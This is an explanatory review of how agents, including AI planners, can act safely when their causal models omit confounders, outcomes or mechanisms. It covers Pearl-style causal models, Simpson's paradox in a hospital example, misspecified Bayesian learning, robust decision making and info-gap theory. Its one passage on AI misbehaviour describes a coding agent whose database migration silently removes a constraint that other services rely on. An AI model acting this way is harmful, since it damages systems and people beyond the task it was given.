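# Acting safely when an agent's causal model is missing important variables

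## What it means for a causal model to lack a variable

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give each one as a function of others. It can be used to predict an action's effects before taking it. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a hospital board or a computer program. Doctors, economists and engineers reason with causal models, and so do some AI systems, which simulate several actions and carry out the one with the best forecast. If the model lacks an important variable, the calculation still returns a definite number, but that number can favour a harmful action.

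Several fields have studied how an agent should act when its causal model lacks important variables. Policy analysts test plans against many possible futures, epidemiologists calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a finding, and some computer scientists design agents that plan for the worst model they cannot rule out. These fields developed their methods largely separately, with different vocabularies and different assumptions about what is missing, so comparing them requires a few definitions and a worked example.

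### Seeing and doing

The standard formal object is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one function for each explained variable, which computes its value from some of the other explained variables and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing the background values and running the functions in order generates one case, such as one patient. Repeating this many times gives the distribution that an observer would record.

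An intervention, usually written do(X = x), replaces the function that determines X with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. X then no longer depends on its former causes, so any change in downstream variables comes from X itself.

Bareinboim and colleagues use two dice to distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference. If we observe that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is zero. Now suppose that somebody reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The difference is then zero with probability 1/6, as it would be without the report. In symbols, P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1 when X is observed, while P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6 when X is set.

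In their medical example, a quarter of patients have an unobserved natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually show a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients who show it. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did, because the drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. The same equations give a survival rate of about 44% under the doctors' existing practice. This is higher than under either uniform rule because the symptom the doctors act on is correlated with the resistance they cannot see. The existing way of making decisions, called the *baseline policy*, can therefore carry information about a variable that is in nobody's model, and an agent that replaces the policy loses that information without knowing it existed.

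### Confounders, outcomes and mechanisms

Resistance in that example is a *hidden confounder*: an unrecorded variable that influences both the action taken in past data and its outcome.

A *missing outcome* is something that the action affects and people care about but the model does not represent. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) opens with a coding agent that runs a database migration. The migration is valid and does what the user asked for, but it silently removes a constraint that other services depend on. If the agent's model covers only whether the migration succeeds, its forecast will omit the damage to those services and show no problem.

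A *missing mechanism* is a causal path absent from the model, often because it becomes active only once the agent acts. In a well-known story, for example, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

These gaps differ in the evidence they leave. A hidden confounder has already affected the historical data, but the agent cannot identify its effect from those data alone. A missing outcome may be recorded in someone else's database that the agent never checked. A mechanism that has not yet started operating may have left no evidence anywhere.

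### The hospital example

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of an illness and half have a severe form, but the hospital does not record which. Clinicians can tell the difference at the bedside, and they treat most mild cases and few severe ones.

| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share treated at present | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
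| Recovery if treated | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Recovery if untreated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The last column shows the true effects of treating everyone and treating no one. With equal numbers of mild and severe patients, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and treating no one gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 0.10 for both mild and severe patients.

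An agent with access to the records, however, sees that treated patients recover more often, because they were less ill to begin with. Mild patients who receive treatment make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the total, and severe patients who receive it make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so 80% of the treated are mild. Their overall recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Among the untreated, the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment looks better overall but is worse within every group.

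Current practice treats half the patients, so the overall recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60. An agent whose model contains only treatment and recovery will predict a rate of 0.70 if everyone is treated, so it will recommend treating everyone. Out of 1,000 patients, 600 recover under current practice. The agent predicts that 700 would recover under its policy, but only 550 would. If no one were treated, 650 would recover.

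More records of the same kind do not help. With a million records, the agent can estimate 0.70 and 0.50 more precisely, but these are the recovery rates observed among treated and untreated patients, not the rates that giving or withholding treatment would produce. The same records could come from a second hospital where severity plays no part and treatment really does raise recovery from 0.50 to 0.70. In both hospitals, 1,000 typical records contain 350 treated patients who recovered, 150 treated patients who did not, and 250 untreated patients with each result. No statistic computed from those records can distinguish the hospitals, even though the right policy in one is the worst policy in the other. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. As part of what they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, they show that for any structural causal model there is another that generates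 the same observations but implies a different effect for some intervention.

To solve this problem, the agent needs a different kind of information. Data on severity would be enough, because the untreated do better by 0.10 within both severity groups. A trial that assigned treatment at random would also be enough. Without either, the agent needs an assumption about how strong a hidden influence could be.

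### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

How an agent can respond depends on what it knows about its own ignorance. If the hospital's agent had the whole table, it still could not predict whether the next patient would recover, but it would know the odds and could choose by comparing 0.65 with 0.55. This is ordinary risk, where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

Suppose instead that the staff suspect treated and untreated patients differ in some way, but cannot agree how large the difference is or whether a month of extra life counts as a recovery. This is *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values. A related term, *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, means uncertainty for which nobody can justify any probabilities. Researchers often represent it formally as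 a set of models without weights.

*Unawareness* means not having a possibility in mind at all, which differs from giving it a low probability. A Bayesian agent updates by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Strong enough evidence can therefore raise a hypothesis from one in a million to near certainty, but no evidence can raise a hypothesis the agent has not included, because it has no prior to multiply.

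Guarantees that Bayesian learning converges to the truth usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, gives a reason to doubt that real agents satisfy this assumption. An agent larger than its environment could model every possible version of that environment, but an agent that is part of the world would also have to contain a full model of itself, which would not fit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of Bayesian agents that predict themselves and one another. It adopts a version of realizability called the grain-of-truth property, which it describes as very powerful because it leads the agents to consistent predictions of themselves and each other.

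When realizability fails, the agent keeps updating with no sign of an error. Under fairly general conditions, its belief concentrates on whichever of its hypotheses comes closest to predicting the data it collects. Suppose the hospital agent starts with 1,000 old records and considers only hypotheses with two numbers, a recovery rate with treatment and one without. Its estimates are 0.70 and 0.50, so it treats everyone. Of the next 1,000 patients, 550 recover. The agent pools them with the 350 recoveries among 500 treated patients in the archive, because nothing in its model separates old patients from new ones, and its estimate for treatment falls to 900 out of 1,500, or 0.60. After 10,000 new patients, the estimate is about 0.56. It approaches 0.55 and never drops below 0.50, which is still the estimate for no treatment because every new patient has been treated. The agent goes on treating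 everyone, increasingly confident that the treatment helps a little.

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo describe resting points of this sort in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given some belief, and of all the beliefs the player can entertain, that one best fits the consequences of the strategy. Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if the behaviour of players with wrong models settles down, it settles at one of these equilibria. Treating everyone in the hospital is an example. The agent's figure for treatment ends up right, but the agent never tests its figure for no treatment, which is off by 0.15.

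An attentive statistician would have noticed that the recovery rate among treated patients had dropped from 0.70 to 0.55, a gap of nearly six standard errors after the first 1,000 new patients. But updating only ranks the hypotheses the agent already has. Checking whether the best one fits the data is a separate step that someone has to build in.

### Why agents need causal models, and how good learned ones are

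*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent cannot cope with change by learning good habits without a causal model. In the paper, an agent receives some observations, makes a decision and obtains a utility, a number that measures how well things went. The environment then shifts through interventions on any of its variables, and the agent knows which shift has occurred. If the agent's *regret*, its shortfall from the best option for the situation that actually occurs, stays small under every such shift, then for almost all environments an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The proof mixes interventions in varying proportions until the agent's preferred decision changes. The proportion at which it changes determines one of the model's parameters, and repeating the procedure recovers the rest.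 When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret.

Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor cannot learn by experimenting on them, and can judge their risks well only by knowing how the treatment affects diseases and side effects, and how these cause symptoms.

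The theorem implies that an agent ignorant of some relevant cause must do badly under some shift, but not whether a particular agent is ignorant in this way. Its coverage also differs between the gaps defined above. The reconstruction covers the variables upstream of the utility, including confounders. If people care about an outcome that the agent's utility does not depend on, the agent can have zero regret by its own measure and know nothing about that outcome. Richens and Everitt also note that a change in the set of environment variables is not naturally an intervention, so the result does not cover a mechanism that introduces new variables. Their proof further assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the part of the environment that determines its utility, which would exclude the hospital. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*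 (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction.

Later theorems vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that observes everything and can achieve many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. Its behaviour then determines the probability P of every transition between states to within √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))). This guarantee is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.07 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, it allows an error of about 0.015, so a model in which the event never happens would also satisfy it. The paper likewise concludes that there can be low-probability transitions that a capable agent need not have learned. A rare side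 effect is the kind of transition that the agent's model could omit.

Full observation is a strong requirement. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) comes closer to the hidden-confounder problem. It considers an unobserved factor that stays fixed throughout an episode and changes how the environment responds. If two values of the factor call for incompatible actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must remember something that distinguishes the two values. This assumes that the agent's history contains evidence of the factor. The hospital's agent decides once for each patient, and nothing in its records reveals how ill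 that patient is.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that it is sensible to assume competence across all goals. They prove that for any suboptimal agent of a simple type, and any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently long goal on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. They offer a procedure that certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. The resulting model is accurate where the agent has passed the relevant tests and has no guarantee of accuracy elsewhere.

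These results concern what an ideal or near-ideal agent must know, but many of the models that systems learn in practice are not explicitly causal. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a predictor, which estimates what is likely to happen next, from a causal model, which specifies mechanisms and so can be used to analyze interventions. Systems such as Dreamer, which plans by predicting future states in a compressed internal code, learn states that need not have any causal meaning.

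Madapathi measured how much the difference matters for safety in seven artificial environments with 10 or 20 variables each. Each planner received six candidate actions, simulated each for three steps, and discarded those it predicted would push a safety variable past a threshold. It then chose the most promising of the rest, or declined to act if none remained. The planners differed only in the model they used to simulate the actions. Madapathi scored their safety violations on a scale where 0 matches an oracle that knows the true equations and 1 matches a planner that assumes its actions have no effect.

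The best results came from a model with a separate mechanism for each observed variable and a learned graph of which variables influence which. It scored 0.25 with 10 variables and 0.41 with 20 (lower is better), while the best models without causal structure scored 0.31 and 0.53. The difference at 10 variables could be noise. For actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training, the gap at 10 variables was wider, 0.18 against 0.28. When the same architecture had to learn its own internal variables, it scored 0.68 and 0.90, worse than the models without causal structure, because an intervention on a learned variable did not match the intended intervention on the real one.

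These scores come from nearly ideal conditions. The agent observed every variable, though with some noise, and the training data came from random interventions, so there was no hidden confounder. In the 10-variable environments, the structured model recovered the true graph without error, yet a quarter of the gap to the oracle remained. Supplying the true graph barely changed that. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to mechanisms fitted from noisy observations and to simulations that start from a noisy reading of the present state. Madapathi also notes that the planner used single predictions with no margin for error.

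An earlier version of the study reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations relative to a Transformer, the network type behind most language models. Madapathi withdrew that claim after discovering that the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run, with no variable depending on any other. The model still passed the safety test because every candidate action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so a planner could pass without knowing any indirect effects.

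## Robust decision making: testing plans against many possible futures

The hospital's agent recommended treating everyone because it made one forecast for each option and picked the option with the best forecast. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts instead run a model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which a plan fails. Then they look for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of conditions. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and colleagues developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a US non-profit research institute. RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the method's uses.

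### Looking for failures instead of making forecasts

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the usual procedure as "predict-then-act", in which analysts combine the evidence into a best estimate of the future and recommend the action that suits it. This works well when the predictions are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise, the parties may argue about projections and never reach a decision, or settle on one projection and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Lempert and colleagues propose starting with a plan and working backward to the assumptions under which it would fail. People who disagree about the chance of a drought can still agree that a plan would fail in one, and that an inexpensive change would prevent the failure.

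Robust decision making does not need a model that predicts well. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) distinguishes two uses of simulation. A consolidative model combines all the relevant knowledge and, once validated, serves as a substitute for the real world. An exploratory model shows what follows from each set of assumptions without favouring any of them.

The distinction came out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations. In 1982, as a British force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered how useful such insight was. Proponents of RDM reply that a model can improve a decision even if nobody trusts any single run. If a water plan fails in nearly every run where rainfall drops by a tenth, planners know that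 the plan depends on rainfall, regardless of how likely such a drop is.

### The steps of an analysis

An analysis begins with four lists, together called XLRM, which the people affected by the decision help to draw up. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors that the decision makers do not control. L stands for policy levers, the actions they could take. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually expressed as a simulation model, and M stands for the measures of performance. In the hospital example, X is the strength of the hidden influence on treatment and recovery, L is the choice of whom to treat, R is the set of equations for recovery, and M is the share of patients who recover.

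Analysts then test each plan in many futures, where a future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. They choose combinations that cover the plausible ranges, without claiming that each is equally likely. Lempert and colleagues describe the example of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, whose 25-year plan from 2005 did not account for climate change. RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases that differed in climate, social and economic conditions, and how well the agency carried out its projects. The agency counted a case as a failure if total costs, including the cost of water shortages, exceeded its best estimate by at least 20%. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

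In the next step, *scenario discovery*, analysts look for what the failures have in common, often using an algorithm called PRIM (the Patient Rule Induction Method). PRIM treats each case as a point in a space with one axis for each uncertain factor. It starts with a box around all the points and repeatedly shaves a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining points. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, each of which can be described simply, for example as "rainfall below this level and demand above that one".

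Analysts judge a box by its *density*, the share of cases inside it that are failures, and its *coverage*, the share of all failures that fall inside it. Shrinking the box usually raises density and lowers coverage, because some failures end up outside. Lempert adds a third criterion, *interpretability*, which means that the boxes and the factors that define them must be few enough for people to understand. The algorithm produces a range of boxes, and the analyst chooses among them.

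Three of the six uncertain factors mattered for the Inland Empire plan. Its costs were high when precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it that seeped into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If even one of these did not happen, the plan generally performed well.

Planners then compare ways to remove the weakness and what each would cost. Often the best candidate is an *adaptive plan*, which combines actions to take now with signposts (trends to monitor), triggers (the levels at which to respond) and contingent actions (the responses). RAND simulated a version of the 2005 plan in which the agency compared projected supply and demand every five years and acted if the gap passed a set threshold. This alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and the storage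 of surplus water from wet years, which cut them to 25. Planners can then put the new plan through the same tests, with new futures added.

An adaptive plan needs a signpost that gives warning in time, but sometimes none exists. Lempert (2016), in *Informing Adaptive Management*, describes tests of Maryland's plan to limit nitrogen in storm water flowing into Chesapeake Bay. The plan fails if rainfall increases, roads and buildings cover more land, or both. Building permits could give early warning of construction, but Lempert found no effective signpost for the change in rainfall.

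### How the measure of robustness changes the hospital's choice

Suppose the hospital's staff suspect a hidden confounder but do not know how strong it is. An analyst could test the three policies in a future with no confounding, one with the full-strength confounding described earlier, and one halfway between. The last column gives each policy's largest regret, or shortfall from the best policy.

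| Policy | No confounding | Half strength | Full strength | Lowest recovery | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Current practice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Current practice scores 0.60 throughout because the hospital has observed that rate directly, and a different explanation of the records does not change it.

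The best available recovery rates in the three futures are 0.70, 0.625 and 0.65. Treating everyone falls short of these by 0, 0 and 0.10, and current practice by 0.10, 0.025 and 0.05. The statistician Leonard Savage's rule of minimizing the largest shortfall, or *regret*, therefore ties the two policies at 0.10. Requiring a recovery rate of at least 0.60 in every future selects current practice, as does *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. Averaging the three futures with equal weights selects treating everyone, at 0.625 against 0.60, as does counting the futures in which each policy comes first.

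Current practice is not the best policy in any of the three futures, yet two of the rules select it. If the requirement were 0.55, treating everyone would also qualify, and at 0.61 no policy would. A hospital might have a good reason to insist on 0.60, such as a duty not to do worse than it does now, but that reason comes from its values, not from the simulation.

The same difficulty appears in real applications. Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, simulated hundreds of water users in the Upper Colorado basin within the state of Colorado. For each user, they varied how large and how frequent shortages had to be to count as unacceptable. Robustness differed greatly between users, and also between definitions for the same user. The factors that caused failure also changed with the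 definition, so scenario discovery can direct planners to different threats depending on which shortages they count as unacceptable. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) includes the ambiguity of the robustness criterion in its table of criticisms of methods for handling uncertainty.

RDM's proponents treat the choice of a measure as part of the framing, rather than expecting one rule to settle the matter, and use the results to clarify what the parties disagree about. In the hospital, let s be the strength of the confounding, from 0 to 1, and suppose that recovery changes evenly between the futures in the table. Treating everyone then gives a recovery rate of 0.70 − 0.15s, and treating no one gives 0.50 + 0.15s. Both equal 0.60 when s is two-thirds. Treating everyone is the best policy below that point, and treating no one is the best above it. The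 staff therefore only have to agree on whether s is more or less than two-thirds, not on its exact value.

The hospital could also adopt an adaptive plan, starting with a trial that assigns treatment to the next 1,000 patients by coin toss. The expected recovery rate in the trial is halfway between the rates for treating everyone and treating no one. This is 0.60 in all three futures, the same as under current practice. The signpost is the difference in recovery rate between treated and untreated patients, which should be 0.20 with no confounding, 0.05 at half strength and −0.10 at full strength. The hospital would then treat everyone if the difference was positive and no one if it was negative. With 500 patients in each group, the difference would have the wrong sign by chance about one time in twenty in the half-strength future. In most real problems, learning requires some sacrifice, and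 many decisions do not allow a trial at all.

### The Colorado River

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), done with agencies from the seven US states that use the river, is one of the most extensive applications of RDM. The river supplies water to nearly 40 million people in those states and to Mexico. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) reports on RAND's work for the study.

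The study combined 1,959 sequences of future streamflow with six scenarios for water demand and two sets of rules for operating the main reservoirs after 2026 to make 23,508 futures. The streamflow sequences came from records of roughly the past century, reconstructions of flow over nearly 1,250 years, a blend of the two, and climate models. For each future, the Bureau's planning model simulated the river month by month until 2060.

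One of the failures it looked for was a deficit at Lee Ferry, where the four upstream states are legally required to pass on a certain amount of water. This happened at least once in about 19% of the futures. The analysis found that two conditions together described most of these cases: an average natural flow below 13.8 million acre-feet a year over the whole period, and an eight-year drought with an average below 11.2 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres, enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) In every 1,000 futures, about 190 had a deficit, and 162 of those met both conditions, a coverage of 85%. About 186 futures met both conditions, so the density was 87% (162 of 186). The description missed 28 futures with a deficit and included 24 without one.

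Planners could describe when a Lee Ferry deficit would occur without using the demand scenarios or the reservoir rules, so for this failure they could concentrate on streamflow. For Lake Mead, the largest reservoir downstream, the corresponding limits were less extreme, at 15 million acre-feet for the long-term average and 13 million for the eight-year drought. The lake fell below the study's critical level of 1,000 feet above sea level in 47% of the futures. The Bureau warns that such percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each future is.

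The study then tested four portfolios of measures. In the simulations, worsening conditions in the river and reservoirs triggered the next measure on a portfolio's list. The Bureau could then separate measures needed soon in most futures from those that could wait. Water conservation by cities and industry was in the first group for all four portfolios. Desalinating seawater on the California coast was needed in only about 15% of futures, and importing water from the Missouri River in about 30%. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective options.

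After 2026, the portfolios cut failures by half or more in every category except flood control. By 2060, they would cost about $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and perhaps $7 billion in the climate-model futures. Some failures remained even in simulations that used every option as soon as it became available.

Evan Bloom's 2015 dissertation at RAND developed the adaptive part of the analysis. Bloom grouped the futures into four scenarios by how much planners would have to do, from business as usual to a "transformative" response. Lempert's 2016 presentation reproduces some of Bloom's timetables. To prepare for flows below the historical average, planners would add nothing by 2020, 1.9 million acre-feet of annual supply or savings by 2030, and 3.9 million by 2060. This would meet the delivery targets in 90% of the futures concerned. The 2060 amount is about a quarter of the 15 million acre-feet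 that the states' 1922 compact divides among them. Planners could also follow this path until 2040 and then switch to a more demanding one if streamflow, reservoir levels and climate forecasts had worsened.

Bloom reintroduced probabilities at the end of the analysis to find out which beliefs would justify which plan. If planners thought a severe decline in supply had about a 30% chance or more, the options in the 2012 study would probably not be enough, and planners would need to consider more drastic changes such as new water markets. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, applied related methods to the negotiations over the river's post-2026 operating rules.

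### Variables that nobody put in the model

The main objection to RDM is that a simulation can vary only the factors its builders included. The hospital's table has three futures because the staff already suspected a hidden influence. Suppose they had not, and an analyst tested the agent's original model by varying its two recovery rates within their margins of error. With 1,000 records, the rates would range from about 0.66 to 0.74 for treated patients and from 0.46 to 0.54 for untreated ones. Treating everyone would come out ahead in every run, however many there were, so the test would make the wrong policy look robust.

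RDM's proponents reply that the simulation is only one part of the process. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method as "deliberation with analysis". Participants examine the results, reconsider their goals and assumptions, and ask the analysts to run new cases. Critics of a plan can propose a factor that the model lacks in each round. Lempert says he aims to manage uncertainty through the choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it.

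A dispute over terrorism insurance gives this reply some support. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large terrorist losses, and in 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the programme. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors, including this compensation, which they let range from 0 to 100% of losses. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the official conclusion. Congress renewed the programme.

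The Inland Empire case is similar, since a second look at the 2005 plan added climate change. But in both cases the missing factor was already familiar. Many people considered the assumption about Congress unrealistic, and water planners in 2007 had certainly heard of climate change. These examples show that a fresh review can correct a known omission, but not how often repeated rounds find something no participant had in mind. Neither case had a comparison group that planned without RDM.

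*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) reports a study by Min Gong and colleagues in which participants managed a simulated fishery using either scenarios or forecasts. Only 5% of the available options were robust to the worst cases. Participants with scenarios chose robust options more often than those with forecasts and paid more attention to bad outcomes. The experimenters supplied the futures, so the study tested how people use a set of possibilities but not whether they notice that one is missing.

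Computers can also search for counterexamples. In an early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, the model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the conclusions were based on six of them. The analysts had an algorithm search the others for a plausible future that would overturn the conclusions, and it found none. Such a search can catch an important input that the analysts overlooked, but only if that input is already in the model.

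A model can be missing important outcomes as well as inputs. The Colorado study tracked indicators for water deliveries, electricity, water quality, floods, recreation and ecology, which helped it find that keeping more water in the reservoirs slightly increased the risk of floods. A study that measured only deliveries would have missed this. Even so, the model could calculate salinity, its indicator of water quality, for only two of the four sources of streamflow. It could not do so for streamflows from the climate models, which produced many of the worst shortages.

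### Which futures to include

Even when a model includes every important variable, the results can depend on which values analysts sample. If the hospital's analyst added futures with confounding at 80% and 90% of full strength, treating no one would become the best policy in three futures out of five instead of one out of three, even though nothing about the hospital had changed. The lowest recovery rates and largest regrets would stay the same, because in this example they depend only on the two extremes. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) adds that analysts usually sample futures sparsely, which can limit the statistical significance of the scenarios they find.

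The Bureau of Reclamation tested its own study for this weakness. Of its 1,959 streamflow sequences, 1,244 came from the long reconstructions and only 112 from climate models, so a simple count would have given the climate models less than 6% of the weight. When the Bureau looked for the conditions that cause failure, it repeated randomly chosen futures until all four sources counted equally. It also tried partial weighting and no weighting, and the conditions it found differed only modestly. However, the proportion of futures that fail must depend on the mix, since Lee Ferry deficits are more common in the climate-model futures.

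Reweighting does not add futures beyond the range the analysts chose. If the hospital's analyst had considered confounding only up to 60% of full strength, treating everyone would have been the best policy in every future, with a recovery rate of at least 0.61. At full strength, its recovery rate is 0.55.

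## Info-gap theory: choosing the plan that tolerates the largest error

An analyst using info-gap theory starts with a single best estimate, works out how wrong it could be before each plan stops meeting a stated requirement, and favours the plan that tolerates the largest error. Testing plans against many futures, by contrast, requires the analyst to decide first which futures to include.

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for decisions where nobody can justify any probabilities. It began in engineering, and *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) lists later uses in monetary policy, the inspection of shipping containers and the protection of an endangered species.

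The theory is attractive for an agent with an incomplete causal model because the agent does not have to name the missing variable. A hidden confounder, a recording error or a change in the patients could each make the hospital's forecast too high. A plan that still meets its requirement when the forecast is up to 0.10 too high does so whatever caused the error.

Ben-Haim combines this idea with *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for seeking a result that meets a stated requirement instead of the best possible one. One of Ben-Haim's examples is an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive the night and should not risk starvation to get more.

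### Nested sets and robustness

An info-gap analysis needs a model that gives the result R(d, u) of each decision d when an uncertain quantity has the value u. It also needs a best estimate of u and a requirement Rc, the lowest acceptable result. The analyst builds a family of sets U(h) around the estimate, where h ≥ 0. Ben-Haim calls h the *horizon of uncertainty*. When h is zero, the set usually contains only the estimate. As h grows, the sets widen, and each contains all the smaller ones. In the simplest case, u is a single number and U(h) contains every value within h of the estimate, but u can also be a list of numbers, a curve or a probability distribution.

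The *robustness* of a decision is the largest horizon at which it is still certain to meet the requirement:

robustness(d, Rc) = max { h : R(d, u) ≥ Rc for every u in U(h) }

If the decision misses the requirement even when the estimate is correct, its robustness is zero.

A second function, *opportuneness*, concerns good surprises. It is the smallest horizon at which a decision could reach some much better result, Rw:

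opportuneness(d, Rw) = min { h : R(d, u) ≥ Rw for some u in U(h) }

High robustness is desirable, and so is low opportuneness, which means that a small error in the estimate could produce the better result. The two functions may favour different decisions.

The sets have no weights. Ben-Haim (2010) stresses that this differs from treating every value in a set as equally likely, which would itself assume a probability distribution. An info-gap model is compatible with infinitely many distributions and does not specify one.

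Raising the requirement never increases a decision's robustness. If the requirement equals the forecast, robustness is normally zero, because any unfavourable error causes a failure. This applies to every decision with an uncertain result, including the one with the best forecast. A good forecast therefore does not show how much error a decision can tolerate at the level the decision maker needs. To find out, analysts plot each decision's robustness against the requirement. When two of these *robustness curves* cross, the preferred decision changes with the requirement.

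### The hospital's choice

The hospital's agent estimates a recovery rate of 0.70 if everyone receives the treatment and 0.50 if no one does. Let U(h) contain every pair of rates in which each is within h of its estimate. The rate under current practice stays at 0.60 as long as the patients and clinicians do not change.

| Policy | Estimated recovery | Error tolerated at a requirement of 0.60 | Error tolerated at a requirement of 0.65 | True recovery |
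|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Current practice | 0.60 | Unlimited | None | 0.60 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | None | None | 0.65 |

If the hospital requires 0.60, current practice is the most robust policy, because it meets the requirement however wrong the two estimates are. If the hospital requires 0.65, current practice is certain to fail, and treating everyone becomes the most robust policy. The true error in both estimates is 0.15, which makes treating everyone the worst of the three policies, so the hospital chooses a worse policy under the higher requirement.

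Opportuneness gives a different comparison. Treating everyone would need a favourable error of 0.05 to reach a recovery rate of 0.75, and treating no one would need 0.25. Current practice could not reach that rate at all.

The choice between a known rate and a higher but uncertain one resembles an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. In the version that Ben-Haim discusses in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn whether black or white wins the prize. If people simply want the best chance of winning, no single estimate of the unknown mixture explains both choices. But suppose they want a chance of at least 0.45 and guess that the unknown urn is half white. The known urn meets that requirement for either colour, while the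 unknown urn does so only if the guess is off by no more than 0.05. Ben-Haim acknowledges that there are many other explanations for these choices, and the experiment doesn't show that people should choose this way.

### When greater robustness means a better chance of success

A plan that tolerates larger errors can be less likely to succeed. Suppose a drug must keep a patient's blood pressure within a safe range, and u is the error in the predicted response. Drug A works if u is between −1 and 5, and drug B works if u is between −2 and 2. Drug B is more robust because it tolerates an error of 2 in either direction, while drug A tolerates only 1. But if most errors fall between 2 and 5, drug A is more likely to work. *Info-Gap Economics* concludes that robustness is not usually a guide to the chance of success when a target has both an upper and a lower limit.

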